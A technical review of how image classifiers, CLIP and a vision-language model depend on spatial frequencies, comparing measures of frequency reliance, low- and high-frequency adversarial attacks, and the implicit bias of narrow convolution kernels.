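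The difference matters more in a photograph, which contains many waves. Lowering the contrast weakens them all in proportion, so every outline stays where it was. Real fog similarly lowers contrast and adds a smooth, bright layer over the scene. Fog noise changes each wave independently, which adds dark and bright blotches that can hide coarse shapes. A network trained on fog noise may learn to rely less on coarse patterns that are still usable in real fog.

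This fits Yin and colleagues' hypothesis that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies with little loss, but loses much of the information about the class if it ignores low ones. They did not test this separately.

The experiment also shows that it is risky to infer which frequencies a network relies on from its accuracy on corruptions. Zhang and colleagues made this inference about a model trained first on half-resolution images and then on full-resolution ones. It was more accurate than an ordinarily trained model on lowered contrast (55.2% versus 51.5%) and less accurate on Gaussian noise (29.6% versus 32.1%), so they concluded that it relied more on high frequencies. They may be right, but in the fog-noise network, the change in accuracy on a low-frequency corruption conflicted with the change in sensitivity to low-frequency waves.

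### Four measures of frequency reliance

The heat map is one of four common ways to measure frequency reliance. Researchers also test the network after removing a frequency band from its input images, compute the spectrum of the network's input gradient, or compute the spectrum of finished adversarial perturbations.

| Measure | What researchers do | What they hold fixed | What they record |
|---|---|---|---|
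| Added waves | Add one frequency or band to the image | Size of the addition | Error rate |
| Removed bands | Delete a band from the image | Limits of the band | Loss of accuracy |
| Input-gradient spectrum | Leave the image unchanged and compute the gradient of the loss | Total power, set to 100% | Share of the gradient at each frequency |
| Perturbation spectrum | Attack the image | Attack and budget | Energy of the perturbation at each frequency |

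A simple linear network shows why these measures can disagree. Suppose its score for a class is the amount of a coarse wave in the image, with a weight of 1, plus the amount of a fine wave, with a weight of 2. The image contains 8 units of the coarse wave and 1 unit of the fine wave, which is roughly the ratio in natural images when the fine wave has eight times the frequency.

| | Coarse wave | Fine wave |
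|---|---|---|
| Change in score after adding 1 unit | 1 | 2 |
| Change in score after removing the wave | 8 | 2 |
| Share of the gradient's power | 20% | 80% |
| Share of the energy of the strongest l2 attack | 20% | 80% |

The network relies mostly on the coarse wave when measured by removal, but the fine wave matters more by the other three measures. These results are consistent because removal takes away only what the image contains, and images contain little of any single fine wave. This helps explain why Lin and colleagues found that networks use high frequencies much less than low and middle ones, while heat maps show that CIFAR-10 networks are very sensitive to high-frequency waves.

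When researchers add waves to images, the results depend on which measure of the waves' size they hold fixed. *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) tests models that process images and text together, adding noise with the same pixel-level error in each frequency band. Accuracy fell most when the noise was in the bands where a separate test had found the models most sensitive to contrast. Vision scientists use a related method, called critical-band masking, on people.

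In *Dissecting the High-Frequency Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Abello, Hirata and Wang (2021) divided the spectrum into bands, setting their widths so that each held an equal share of what they call energy, and deleted one band at a time. The third and fourth of five bands mattered most on CIFAR-10, while lower bands mattered more on the larger ImageNet pictures. The results varied much more between datasets than between networks.

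When Abello and colleagues divided each loss of accuracy by the squared pixel error that the deletion caused, the ranking changed, and middle or high frequencies ranked highest in every dataset. This happens because the researchers define a band's "energy" as the sum of its waves' amplitudes, not of their squares. For example, ten waves of amplitude 10 and a hundred waves of amplitude 1 both have an energy of 100, but the sums of their squared amplitudes are 1,000 and 100. Deleting the many weak waves, as in a high-frequency band, therefore distorts the image much less.

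Removing frequencies from images can also show the effects of changes in training methods. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024) compares many ImageNet models on filtered images and finds that newer training recipes mostly improve accuracy on high-pass images and change it little on low-pass ones.

Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, avoid altering the image at all. They compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, average it over the colour channels and take its Fourier transform F. They show that this transform is the gradient with respect to the image's own Fourier coefficients, so F(u, v) gives the loss's response to a tiny change at frequency (u, v). The Fourier-sensitivity at radius k is the share of the total power in a ring around the centre:

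P(k) = Σ |F(u, v)|² over the ring at radius k / Σ |F(u, v)|² over all rings

They average P(k) over 1,000 images, leaving out overall brightness. By this measure, standard ImageNet networks were most sensitive to middle frequencies, standard CIFAR-10 networks to high frequencies, and adversarially trained networks to low frequencies.

In this measure, a ring at twice the radius contains about twice as many frequencies, so a gradient with equal power at every frequency would look tilted towards high frequencies. On a heat map, which shows each frequency separately, the same network could look uniform. The shares also always add up to 100%, so tripling how strongly a network's loss responds to every wave would leave its Fourier-sensitivity unchanged, even though the network might become far easier to fool.

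The measures agree on large differences between datasets. *Impact of Spatial Frequency Based Constraints on Adversarial Robustness* (Bernhard, Moellic and colleagues, 2021) compared networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographs of house-number digits. On the heat map, the SVHN network was sensitive to low frequencies but not to high ones, while the CIFAR-10 network was sensitive to both. Filtering the test images showed the same difference, as did the gradient measure of Krishnamachari and colleagues.

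They agree less about differences between training methods. Krishnamachari and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with a penalty on the share of the gradient outside a chosen band, then tested them with low-pass filtering at radius 5 and with added waves of length 4. The last column is an average over all frequencies.

| Training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy on low-pass images | Accuracy with added waves |
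|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.9% | 18.6% | 31.5% |
| Penalty favouring low frequencies | 87.1% | 78.3% | 47.5% |
| Penalty favouring middle frequencies | 90.6% | 46.2% | 54.3% |

The network that favoured low frequencies performed best when fine detail was removed, but the one that favoured middle frequencies performed best when waves were added. Either could therefore look more robust, depending on the test.

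The measures also give different results for noise training. On the heat maps of Yin and colleagues, it had much the same effect as adversarial training, but Krishnamachari and colleagues, using the gradient measure, found only a slight shift towards low frequencies. On low-pass images at radius 5, the noise-trained network had an accuracy of 19.5%, close to the standard network's 18.6%, while the adversarially trained network reached 67.5%. The two groups used different network designs, which may explain part of the disagreement. Noise training may also teach a network to withstand large random noise while it still depends on fine detail in clean images.

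The perturbation spectrum is usually closest to the gradient spectrum, since PGD follows the gradient. Krishnamachari and colleagues plotted both and found a close match, even for networks whose frequency sensitivity they had deliberately changed. The match may not be exact, because PGD recomputes the gradient after every step and, under an l-infinity budget, keeps only its sign.

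## Whether adversarial perturbations are high-frequency

A linear model shows why the spectrum of a PGD perturbation follows that of the network's gradient. It also shows that a network can be vulnerable at low frequencies even when its adversarial perturbations have most of their energy at high frequencies.

### The best perturbation in a linear model

When an image x changes by a small perturbation δ, the loss changes almost in proportion:

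L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g · δ

Here g is the gradient, and g · δ multiplies the gradient at each pixel by the change there and adds up the results. Among all perturbations with l2 length ε, the one that raises the loss most points in the same direction as the gradient:

δ = ε · g / ‖g‖, which raises the loss by ε‖g‖

This perturbation is a rescaled copy of the gradient, so it has the same spectrum.

Now split the gradient into a low-frequency part g_low and a high-frequency part g_high. Waves of different frequencies are at right angles to each other, so the energies add up: ‖g‖² = ‖g_low‖² + ‖g_high‖². An attacker who may use only low frequencies does best by following g_low, which raises the loss by ε‖g_low‖. To do as much damage as the unrestricted attack, this attacker needs a perturbation that is longer by a factor of

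‖g‖ / ‖g_low‖ = 1/√s

where s is the share of the gradient's energy at low frequencies.

In the earlier example of a network with a weight of 1 on a coarse wave and 2 on a fine one, the coarse wave has 20% of the gradient's energy. An unrestricted attack of length 1 changes the score by √(1² + 2²), or about 2.24. A purely coarse attack of the same length changes it by 1, so it would have to be about 2.24 times as long to have the same effect.

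| Share of gradient energy at low frequencies | Length needed using only low frequencies | Length needed using only high frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 20% | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 10% | 3.2 | 1.05 |
| 5% | 4.5 | 1.03 |
| 1% | 10 | 1.01 |

Lengths are relative to the unrestricted attack. If the attacker avoids high frequencies, the required length grows slowly, as the inverse square root of the low-frequency energy share. It reaches ten times the unrestricted length only when that share falls to 1%. Whether a network's weakness is "high-frequency" is therefore a matter of degree, and it is more useful to measure how much larger the perturbation budget must be in one band than in another.

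In a real network these ratios are only approximate, because the gradient changes as the image changes.

### The spectra of PGD perturbations

Yin and colleagues ran PGD on every test image and averaged the amplitude at each frequency over the perturbations that caused an error. For a network with standard training, the average spectrum was almost flat. The perturbations therefore had a larger share of high frequencies than a photograph does, but they did not favour high frequencies over low ones. For an adversarially trained network, the spectrum resembled that of natural images, with most of the amplitude at low frequencies.

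Bernhard and colleagues also found a nearly uniform perturbation spectrum for a standard CIFAR-10 network. When they trained a network on images that kept only the central 12-by-12 square of their spectrum, perturbations against it were mostly low-frequency. The perturbation spectrum thus depends on which frequencies the network has learned to use.

A perturbation with equal energy at every frequency has most of its energy at high frequencies, because there are more of them. In a 32-by-32 image, only 289 of the 1,024 frequencies have at most 8 cycles in each direction, half the maximum. Such a perturbation would have 28% of its energy at those frequencies and the other 72% at higher ones. If the gradient also had equal energy at every frequency, then under the linear model an attack limited to those 289 frequencies would need to be only 1.9 times as long as an unrestricted one.

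Yin and colleagues warn that these statistics depend on how the attacker constructs the perturbation, and that overlooking this has led to many false claims about detecting attacks. For example, some of the high-frequency energy in an l-infinity perturbation comes from the attack's sign step and not from the network. If a gradient is one slow wave across eight pixels, with values 0.92, 0.38, −0.38, −0.92, −0.92, −0.38, 0.38, 0.92, its signs are 1, 1, −1, −1, −1, −1, 1, 1. About 15% of the energy in these signs belongs to a wave with three cycles, which the gradient did not contain.

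### Attacks on one frequency at a time

To find out which frequencies an attack could use, Maiya and colleagues confined PGD to chosen ones. Their l-infinity step is

δ = α · sign( D⁻¹( M ⊙ D(∇L) ) )

D is the discrete cosine transform, and the mask M multiplies each coefficient of the gradient by 1 to keep it or by 0 to delete it. D⁻¹ turns the result back into an image, and α is the step size. Taking the sign puts some energy back into frequencies that the mask removed. The l2 version avoids this by rescaling the filtered gradient instead.

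They attacked ResNet-18 networks at each of 64 frequencies in turn and measured the remaining accuracy. On CIFAR-10, attacks at higher frequencies were more successful against the standard network. On ImageNet and TinyImageNet, a smaller version with 200 classes, the networks were most vulnerable at low to middle frequencies. The gradients that PGD followed showed the same tendency. The pattern was similar for VGG-16, an older convolutional design. It was also similar for l2 attacks, so leakage from the sign step doesn't explain the difference between datasets.

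Image size might explain the difference between the datasets, because the 64 frequencies are defined on 8-by-8-pixel blocks. A CIFAR-10 image is four blocks wide, while a 224-pixel ImageNet image is 28 blocks wide. A wave with two cycles per block counts as low-frequency in both, but it has 8 cycles per image on CIFAR-10 and 56 on ImageNet, so "low" includes much finer detail, relative to the whole image, on ImageNet. Maiya and colleagues tested this explanation by shrinking the ImageNet and TinyImageNet images and training new networks on them. The gradients behaved similarly, which suggests that the content of the datasets matters as well as the size of the images.

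They also tested how much accuracy depends on having each frequency band in the training images. They divided the 64 frequencies into four bands, deleted a random portion of one band from the training images, and tested the resulting network on complete images. They trained 36 networks per dataset, one for each combination of band and nine deletion rates. Deleting 90% of the lowest band reduced accuracy by about 2 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 10 on TinyImageNet and 35 on ImageNet. Deleting most of the highest band made little or no difference on TinyImageNet and ImageNet.

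This fits the attack results but is less direct evidence. Because the deletions were random, a network could still receive each low frequency some of the time. The small loss on CIFAR-10 shows that a network can learn to work with few low frequencies, but a network with standard training may still depend on them.

CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, both contain 32-by-32 images, so their frequencies can be compared directly. Bernhard and colleagues found that the average spectrum of SVHN images was narrower than that of CIFAR-10 images and concentrated at low frequencies. As they filtered out more of the high frequencies before training, accuracy fell more slowly on SVHN than on CIFAR-10. These results, together with the SVHN network's insensitivity to high-frequency waves, support the view that the frequencies at which a network is vulnerable depend on which frequencies carry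 the dataset's useful information.

Bernhard and colleagues concluded that perturbations confined to high frequencies do not work well. They trained networks on high-pass images, made perturbations against those networks with a budget of 0.03 (just under 8/255), and tested them on a standard network. The narrower the band of high frequencies, the fewer errors the perturbations caused. But this test measures transfer, which also requires the two networks to share a weakness. In experiments by Maiya and colleagues, the most successful attacks were high-frequency ones computed directly against the standard CIFAR-10 network. The transfer results show that a network trained only on fine detail is a poor guide to an ordinary network's weaknesses.

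Perturbations transferred better in the other direction. Those made against the standard networks reduced the accuracy of the high-pass networks to about 10% on CIFAR-10, 20% on SVHN and 50% on a ten-class selection from ImageNet, almost regardless of the filter. The high-frequency parts of ordinary perturbations can therefore greatly reduce the accuracy of networks that receive only high frequencies.

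### Low-frequency attacks on ImageNet

*Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (Guo, Frank and Weinberger, 2018) measured how much larger a perturbation must be when it contains only low frequencies. It used the Carlini-Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest perturbation that causes an error rather than the most damaging one within a size limit, and removed all but the lowest frequencies from the gradient at each step. The table shows the results for 224 by 224 pixel ImageNet images. The last column is the square root of the ratio between the average squared errors.

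| Highest frequency allowed in each direction | Adjustable values | Success rate | Length relative to unrestricted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 112 cycles (no restriction) | 150,528 | 100% | 1 |
| 14 cycles | 2,352 | 100% | 1.6 |
| 7 cycles | 588 | 95.5% | 2.4 |
| 3.5 cycles | 147 | 56.0% | 2.4 |

When restricted to one sixty-fourth of the frequencies, the attack still succeeded on every image, with a perturbation just 1.6 times as long as the unrestricted attack's. The restricted attack changed a typical pixel value by about 2 of the 255 steps in an 8-bit image, compared with 1.3 for the unrestricted attack. An attacker can therefore avoid all fine detail by using a modestly larger perturbation. At the coarsest frequencies, however, 44% of the attacks failed.

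In the linear model, a length ratio of 1.6 would mean that this small set of frequencies contains about 40% of the gradient's energy. Most of the energy would still lie above 14 cycles, yet each low frequency would contain far more than its equal share. This also explains a result with random noise. A random perturbation of length ε, spread over d frequencies, typically changes the loss by about

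ε · ‖g_S‖ / √d

where g_S is the part of the gradient at those frequencies. If one sixty-fourth of the frequencies contains 40% of the energy, random noise confined to them should change the loss by √(0.4 × 64), or about five times as much as noise of equal length spread over the whole spectrum. Guo and colleagues indeed found that low-frequency noise caused errors more often, and the best cut-off among those they tried was the same 14 cycles.

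Limiting perturbations to low frequencies helps attackers who cannot see a network's gradient, because many of their methods try random changes and check the network's output. The restriction cut the number of queries by a factor of about four for one such method and two for another.

Restricting an attack to low frequencies shrinks its search space, which might by itself make the attack more efficient. Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, tested this by comparing four masks that kept equal numbers of cosine frequencies: the lowest, the highest, a middle set and a random set. They used 1,000 images, with a perturbation budget of 16/255 for causing any error and 32/255 for causing a chosen one. The low-frequency mask always did better than the other three, so the smaller search space alone does not explain its advantage.

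Against a network with standard training, the unrestricted attack was stronger than the low-frequency attack. Against an adversarially trained network, the low-frequency attack was stronger after one step, and also after ten steps when the aim was a chosen wrong class. When any error counted as success, ten unrestricted steps already succeeded consistently, and the low-frequency mask gave no advantage.

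An unrestricted attacker with the same budget could use the same low-frequency perturbations, so when the restricted attack does better, the unrestricted one must have failed to find them in so few steps. Sharma and colleagues argue that adversarial training had left more weaknesses at low frequencies, so a search confined to those frequencies found one sooner. They also tested defences that first apply filters or other transformations to the image. When perturbations were computed without taking these transformations into account, low-frequency ones survived the defences much better than unrestricted ones did.

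Sharma and colleagues did not find this advantage on CIFAR-10, where they tested the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues. They attribute this to the images' small size, which leaves too few frequencies for the mask to make much difference.

At 16/255, low-frequency perturbations were visible, while Sharma and colleagues judged unrestricted ones imperceptible. Perturbations with the same l-infinity budget can therefore differ in visibility, which weakens the comparison if an adversarial perturbation has to be hard to see. However, Maiya and colleagues found low-frequency perturbations imperceptible on ImageNet at 4/255, and the low-frequency perturbations of Guo and colleagues were also imperceptible.

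### Filtering finished perturbations

Another approach is to make a perturbation in the usual way and then remove part of it. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, applied low-pass filters of increasing width to both clean and attacked images. On CIFAR-10, convolutional networks classified the two with equal accuracy when only the lowest frequencies were left. As the filter let through higher frequencies, accuracy on the attacked images rose to a peak of around 40% and then fell to zero, while accuracy on the clean images kept rising to its normal level.

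The curve rises because a wider filter gives the network more information about the object, and falls once the filter is wide enough that the harmful part of the perturbation outweighs that information. Chen and colleagues got similar curves on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet and with four attacks, though the peak's position varied with the dataset.

They also combined the lower frequencies of an attacked picture with the higher frequencies of the original, and vice versa. This avoids blurring, so the network always receives a complete image. The middle and high frequencies of the perturbation caused most of the damage in a standard convolutional network, while the low and middle frequencies did in an adversarially trained one. The filtering tests suggested that low and middle frequencies also matter most for transformers.

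Chen and colleagues conclude that filtering out middle and high frequencies can effectively reduce the vulnerability of convolutional networks, but their attacker did not know about the filter. In the linear model, each frequency band of the best perturbation contributes to the rise in the loss in proportion to its energy. If 80% of the energy is at high frequencies, deleting them removes 80% of the rise. But an attacker who knows about the filter can put the whole budget into low frequencies and achieve √0.2, or about 45%, of the original rise instead of 20%. Filtering a finished perturbation can therefore make the network's vulnerability seem much more dependent on high frequencies than it is.

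### CLIP and vision-language models

Two papers from 2026 seem to disagree about newer models. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* reports that low-frequency attacks on CLIP are inefficient, while *Same Answer, Different Representations* reports that attacks on a vision-language model work about equally well at low and high frequencies.

In experiments on CLIP, researchers confined PGD attacks to one frequency band at a time and measured how far each attack shifted the model's internal features. Attacks at up to 30 cycles shifted the features only slightly when the budget was below 4/255. Low-frequency attacks needed a budget of about 16/255 to shift the features as far as high-frequency attacks did with 2/255, and they left visible wavy patterns.

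The researchers also measured the gradient's energy in four versions of CLIP and found that low frequencies accounted for 5.2% to 11.0% of it. The share was 11.0% in their default version, so the linear model predicts that a low-frequency perturbation needs to be √(89.0/11.0), or about 2.8, times as long as a high-frequency one. The measured ratio of 8 is much larger.

The l-infinity budget may explain part of the gap. A smooth wave reaches the limit only at its crests and troughs, so its l2 length is about 71% that of a pattern that changes every pixel by the full amount. Allowing for this raises the prediction to about 4. The rest of the gap may come from changes in the gradient during the attack, or from the difference between moving features and raising a classification loss.

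The low frequencies' 11% share of the energy also doesn't necessarily mean that CLIP is especially sensitive to each high frequency. If "low" means a radius of up to 30 cycles, as in the attack experiment, low frequencies make up less than 6% of a 224-by-224 spectrum, so they would contain about twice as much energy as they would if it were spread evenly. High frequencies would then dominate as a group because there are so many of them, as on the ImageNet network of Guo and colleagues.

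The paper offers a mathematical explanation for why low-frequency attacks are weak, but the explanation assumes much of what it is meant to show. The paper defines a penalty for any difference between the features of an image and those of a blurred copy, and shows that reducing this penalty works against an adversarial perturbation. Because the derivation assumes from the start that the perturbation is almost entirely high-frequency, it explains why blurring undoes such a perturbation, but not why a low-frequency one would need to be larger to succeed.

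CLIP is also vulnerable to coarse changes. An attack that altered the colours of the whole image, without the usual per-pixel limit, reduced its ImageNet accuracy from 63.9% to 2.2%. The effect persisted after low-pass filtering, and the paper's defence raised accuracy only to 3.7%.

*Same Answer, Different Representations* tested Qwen3-VL-2B, a model that answers questions about images, on 400 multiple-choice questions. PGD with a budget of 8/255 succeeded in 81% of cases when it could use all frequencies, 79% when limited to low frequencies and 82% when limited to high frequencies. The researchers conclude that the model's decisions depend on both low and high frequencies.

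The difference in budgets could explain the whole disagreement. The CLIP experiment compared the budgets needed for equal damage, while the Qwen experiment compared success rates at one budget. Suppose a high-frequency attack starts to succeed at 1/255 and a low-frequency attack at 8/255, the ratio found for CLIP. Both would then succeed in a test at 8/255. These numbers are realistic for CLIP, since ten steps of unrestricted PGD at 1/255 reduce its ImageNet accuracy to zero. Equal success rates at a large budget therefore cannot show that the two bands are equally easy to attack.

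The tasks differ as well. Random noise in any band changed about half of Qwen's answers, so much of the attack's success may not depend on an adversarial pattern. That figure is surprisingly high, since rotating the pictures changed only 12% of answers on the same benchmark, and random noise of up to 4/255 had little effect on CLIP's features. Qwen has to choose between a few answers, and when it finds them almost equally likely, a perturbation in any band could change its choice, even if its image features were more sensitive to one band.

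A difference between the models is harder to rule out. The CLIP researchers say that the image-processing part of Qwen2.5-VL, an earlier model in the same family, has the same weakness at middle and high frequencies. Their main evidence is that their defence, which uses low-pass filtering, raised the model's accuracy at describing attacked images from 18% to 57%. But they tested the defence on perturbations that had already been made, so the result doesn't show how well a low-frequency attack would work. The general type of network doesn't settle the question either, because CLIP's image models are transformers, and Chen and colleagues found that low and middle frequencies did the most damage to the transformers they tested.

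To separate these explanations, researchers would need to attack both models on the same task, in each frequency band, at several budgets starting well below 1/255. They would also need to compare the results with random noise of the same size and frequency. If low-frequency attacks on Qwen also needed several times the budget, the two papers would agree.

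## How local convolution kernels favour high-frequency perturbations

The spectrum of a perturbation follows that of the network's gradient, which depends on what the network has learned. In *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples*, Ortega Caro, Ju and colleagues (2020) argue that convolutional networks tend to learn high-frequency features partly because of how they are built. A revised version appeared in a journal as *Translational symmetry in convolutions with localized kernels causes an implicit bias* (Caro, Ju and colleagues, 2024).

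Their argument depends on two properties of convolutional layers. The kernels (filters) are usually only a few pixels wide, and a layer uses the same kernel at every position, which is called weight sharing.

### From narrow kernels to high frequencies

The argument has three steps:

1. Because of weight sharing, a convolution multiplies the strength of each wave in the image by a fixed number that depends only on the kernel.
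2. A kernel that is narrow in space has a broad spectrum, so it cannot pick out a few frequencies and block the rest.
3. Training a stack of such layers therefore spreads the network's weight over many frequencies, including high ones.

For example, the row of pixels 9, 3, 1, 3 has Fourier coefficients of size 16 (no variation), 8 (one cycle) and 4 (two cycles). The earlier filter that subtracts each pixel's right-hand neighbour multiplies these by 0, 1.41 and 2, while a kernel that adds the neighbour multiplies them by 2, 1.41 and 0. A kernel has to cover all four pixels to keep only the first coefficient. This trade-off between width in space and width in frequency is a form of the Fourier uncertainty principle.

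The third step doesn't follow from the first two, because a narrow kernel must have a broad frequency response but can still favour low frequencies. For example, the kernel that adds two neighbouring pixels removes the highest frequency completely.

Ortega Caro and colleagues offer a proof for linear networks, but it has the same gap. It starts from an inequality that sets a minimum for the high-frequency part of a narrow kernel, but this minimum doesn't determine how much high-frequency content a trained kernel will have. The proof then assumes that the low-frequency share of a whole stack is at most the product of the layers' shares, which is false for smoothing kernels. In a row of eight pixels, the kernel (1, 1) has 92.7% of its energy below three cycles. Applying it twice is the same as applying (1, 2, 1), which has 98.6% of its energy there. The evidence for the third step is therefore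 experimental.

### The result for linear networks

The hypothesis grew out of a theorem in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Linear Convolutional Networks* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018). An implicit bias is a tendency of training to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. The theorem concerns linear networks, which have several layers but no nonlinear steps, so the whole network computes a single weighted sum of the pixels, ⟨x, β⟩. Fully connected layers, in which every unit receives every input, and convolutional layers can both produce any weights β, but gradient descent reaches different weights with each.

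With fully connected layers, β converges in direction to the solution with the smallest l2 length that satisfies

yₙ · ⟨xₙ, β⟩ ≥ 1 for every training image xₙ

where yₙ is +1 for one class and −1 for the other. With convolutional layers whose kernels are as wide as the image, training instead favours a small value of

( Σₖ |β̂[k]|^(2/L) )^(L/2)

subject to the same condition. Here β̂ is the Fourier transform of β, and L is the number of layers, including a fully connected last one. Strictly, the theorem shows only that training reaches a stationary point of this problem, which need not be the best solution.

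This penalty is smaller when weights of a given l2 length are concentrated at few frequencies. Weights with amplitudes of 3 and 4 at two frequencies have an l2 length of 5, as do weights with a single amplitude of 5. For L = 2, the penalty is 7 for the first and 5 for the second, and for L = 4 it is 13.9 and 5. Deeper networks are therefore more strongly biased towards few frequencies, but the theorem doesn't determine whether these will be high or low.

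Jagadeesan, Razenshteyn and Gunasekar (2021), in *Inductive Bias of Multi-Channel Linear Convolutional Networks with Bounded Weight Norm*, explain this by the size of the weights. In a two-layer network, β̂[k] is the product of one Fourier coefficient from each layer. The smallest sum of squares that gives a particular product is twice the product's absolute value. For example, 2 and 2 give a product of 4 with a sum of squares of 8, while 1 and 4 give the same product with a sum of 17. Summed over all frequencies, this minimum is 2 · Σ|β̂[k]|. Gradient descent tends towards solutions with small weights, and so towards a small sum of amplitudes.

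The theorem of Gunasekar and colleagues assumes two classes that a linear function can separate perfectly, an exponential loss, and kernels that span the whole image and wrap around its edges. It also assumes that the training loss goes to zero and that the weights and gradients settle into fixed directions. Yun, Krishnan and Mobahi (2020), in *A Unifying View on Implicit Bias in Training Linear Neural Networks*, removed some of the convergence assumptions, but they point out that results for full-length kernels provide little insight into small ones.

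### What the linear theory implies for narrow kernels

The calculation for full-width kernels fails for narrow ones because a narrow kernel cannot set each of its Fourier coefficients separately. Jagadeesan and colleagues worked out the two-layer case for other widths. A kernel one pixel wide gives a plain l2 penalty, with no preference for any frequency. For a width of two pixels and a row of D pixels, the penalty is proportional to the square root of

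min over α of Σₖ |β̂[k]|² / (1 + α · cos(2πk/D)), with α between −1 and 1

A positive α makes low frequencies cheap and a negative α makes high frequencies cheap. The data determine which is better.

With a single training image, the formula favours low frequencies when neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, as in photographs. The table shows β̂ for the row 9, 3, 1, 3, scaled so that the first coefficient is 16.

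| Kernel width | No variation | One cycle | Two cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel | 16 | 8 | 4 |
| 2 pixels | 16 | 4 | 0 |
| 4 pixels (full width) | 16 | 0 | 0 |

Narrower kernels leave more high-frequency weight, as the hypothesis predicts. But a fully connected network would learn the same β̂ as the one-pixel kernel, so it would have more high-frequency weight than the two-pixel convolution, whereas the hypothesis predicts that it would have less. A real dataset could behave differently, because the differences between its classes may lie at high frequencies even though low frequencies dominate each photograph.

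The same theory also links convolution to a form of robustness. If an attacker may change every Fourier coefficient by up to ε, a linear network's score can change by at most ε · Σ|β̂[k]|. A two-layer, full-width convolutional network tends to keep this sum small. *Training Efficiency and Robustness in Deep Learning* (2021) shows that linear convolutional models resist these attacks. *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (2021) adds that the attacks succeed with smaller perturbations at high frequencies than at low ones.

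### Experiments on kernel width and weight sharing

Caro and colleagues trained small networks on greyscale CIFAR-10 images with kernels from 3 to 32 pixels wide, the full width of the image. They measured the share of energy in the networks' overall weights β that lay outside a central band of low frequencies. This share fell as the kernels got wider, and the effect was stronger with three hidden layers than with one.

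They also compared three designs on five datasets: convolutions with narrow kernels, convolutions with full-width kernels, and locally connected layers, which have narrow kernels but separate weights at each position. For each network, they found the half-power frequency, below which half the energy lies, of the weights and of PGD perturbations. Both were highest for narrow convolutions on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. Locally connected layers lacked this effect despite their narrow kernels, so weight sharing seems to be necessary for it.

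The first version of the paper also reports how widely the perturbations spread over the spectrum. In nonlinear CIFAR-10 networks, the amplitudes of an average perturbation added up to 665 for narrow convolutions, 587 for locally connected layers, 534 for fully connected layers and 405 for full-width convolutions. The l2 lengths varied much less, from 20.6 to 24.6. Perturbations against networks with narrow convolutions were therefore the most spread out, although this measure doesn't distinguish high frequencies from low ones.

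In another experiment, the researchers generated a random pattern for each CIFAR-10 class, confined to one frequency band, and added it to all training and test images of that class. A network that learned the patterns could classify every image correctly. Without the patterns, the linear networks' accuracy was about 40%. The table gives their accuracy with them.

| Linear network | Hidden layers | Low-frequency signal | Medium-frequency signal | High-frequency signal |
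|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow convolution | 1 | 100% | 50.0% | 53.6% |
| Narrow convolution | 3 | 100% | 94.2% | 98.5% |
| Locally connected | 1 | 100% | 44.4% | 46.2% |
| Locally connected | 3 | 100% | 47.4% | 54.7% |
| Full-width convolution | 1 | 100% | 41.0% | 41.4% |
| Full-width convolution | 3 | 100% | 39.8% | 41.0% |
| Fully connected | 1 | 99.8% | 41.5% | 41.4% |
| Fully connected | 3 | 100% | 46.4% | 41.2% |

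The signals differed in strength across the three bands, so the columns are not directly comparable. Within the high-frequency column, every network received the same signal, but only the deep network with narrow, shared kernels learned it almost perfectly. This is the best evidence for the hypothesis, because all of these networks can represent the same or nearly the same linear functions. The large effect depends on depth, since a single hidden layer of narrow convolution did about as well as three locally connected layers.

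### From linear to deep nonlinear networks

The survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) describes the study of linear networks as a first step towards understanding nonlinear ones. The theorem does not cover even the linear experiments on CIFAR-10, because it requires perfectly separable data and a linear network cannot fit the full CIFAR-10 training set.

A nonlinear network has no single β, because each pixel's effect depends on the rest of the image. Caro and colleagues instead used the gradient of the output with respect to the image. By this measure, the difference between full-width convolutional and fully connected networks was similar in linear and nonlinear networks.

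The table of hidden signals covers only linear networks, but Ortega Caro and colleagues included nonlinear ones in an earlier test. They scattered each class's signal over a random 10% of frequencies. Accuracy rose from 56.7% to 97.8% for a nonlinear network with narrow convolutions, from 52.4% to 87.2% with full-width convolutions, and from 48.5% to 54.9% with fully connected layers. This suggests that nonlinear convolutional networks also learn signals at scattered frequencies easily. The experiment doesn't directly test for a preference for high frequencies, although most frequencies in a random selection are fairly high.

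The weights and perturbations have the same spectrum in the linear model, but in these experiments the rank correlation between their spectra was between 0.24 and 0.50. The researchers suggest that the correlation is weaker because an attack needs only some of the network's features to cause an error. The sign step of l-infinity attacks could also weaken it, as could having ten classes, since an attack then follows the difference between two classes' weights.

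Caro and colleagues attacked published ImageNet models. The perturbations for purely convolutional models had higher half-power frequencies than those for attention-based models, and those for hybrids fell in between. These models differ in more than their use of convolution, so the comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments on small networks.

This evidence does not show that narrow kernels make a network easier to fool. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, PGD with 1,000 steps and a perturbation budget of 8/255 succeeded at least 99.7% of the time against every design, including fully connected networks. The first version of the paper states that avoiding narrow convolutions reduces the high-frequency bias but not the overall susceptibility to attack. But because almost every attack succeeded, the experiments cannot show whether some designs would have resisted attacks with a smaller budget.

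### Different spectra from the same architecture

Maiya and colleagues found that ResNet-18 was most vulnerable at high frequencies on CIFAR-10 but at low to middle frequencies on ImageNet. Since the network design was the same, this suggests that narrow kernels alone do not determine which frequencies a network is most vulnerable to.

Caro and colleagues accept that the dataset matters. On MNIST, their designs had similar perturbation spectra, which they attribute to the lack of useful high-frequency information in the digits. Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, was also an exception. Their abstract nevertheless describes the effect as independent of the training dataset. It would be more accurate to say that narrow convolutions make a network more likely to use high frequencies when they help with the task.

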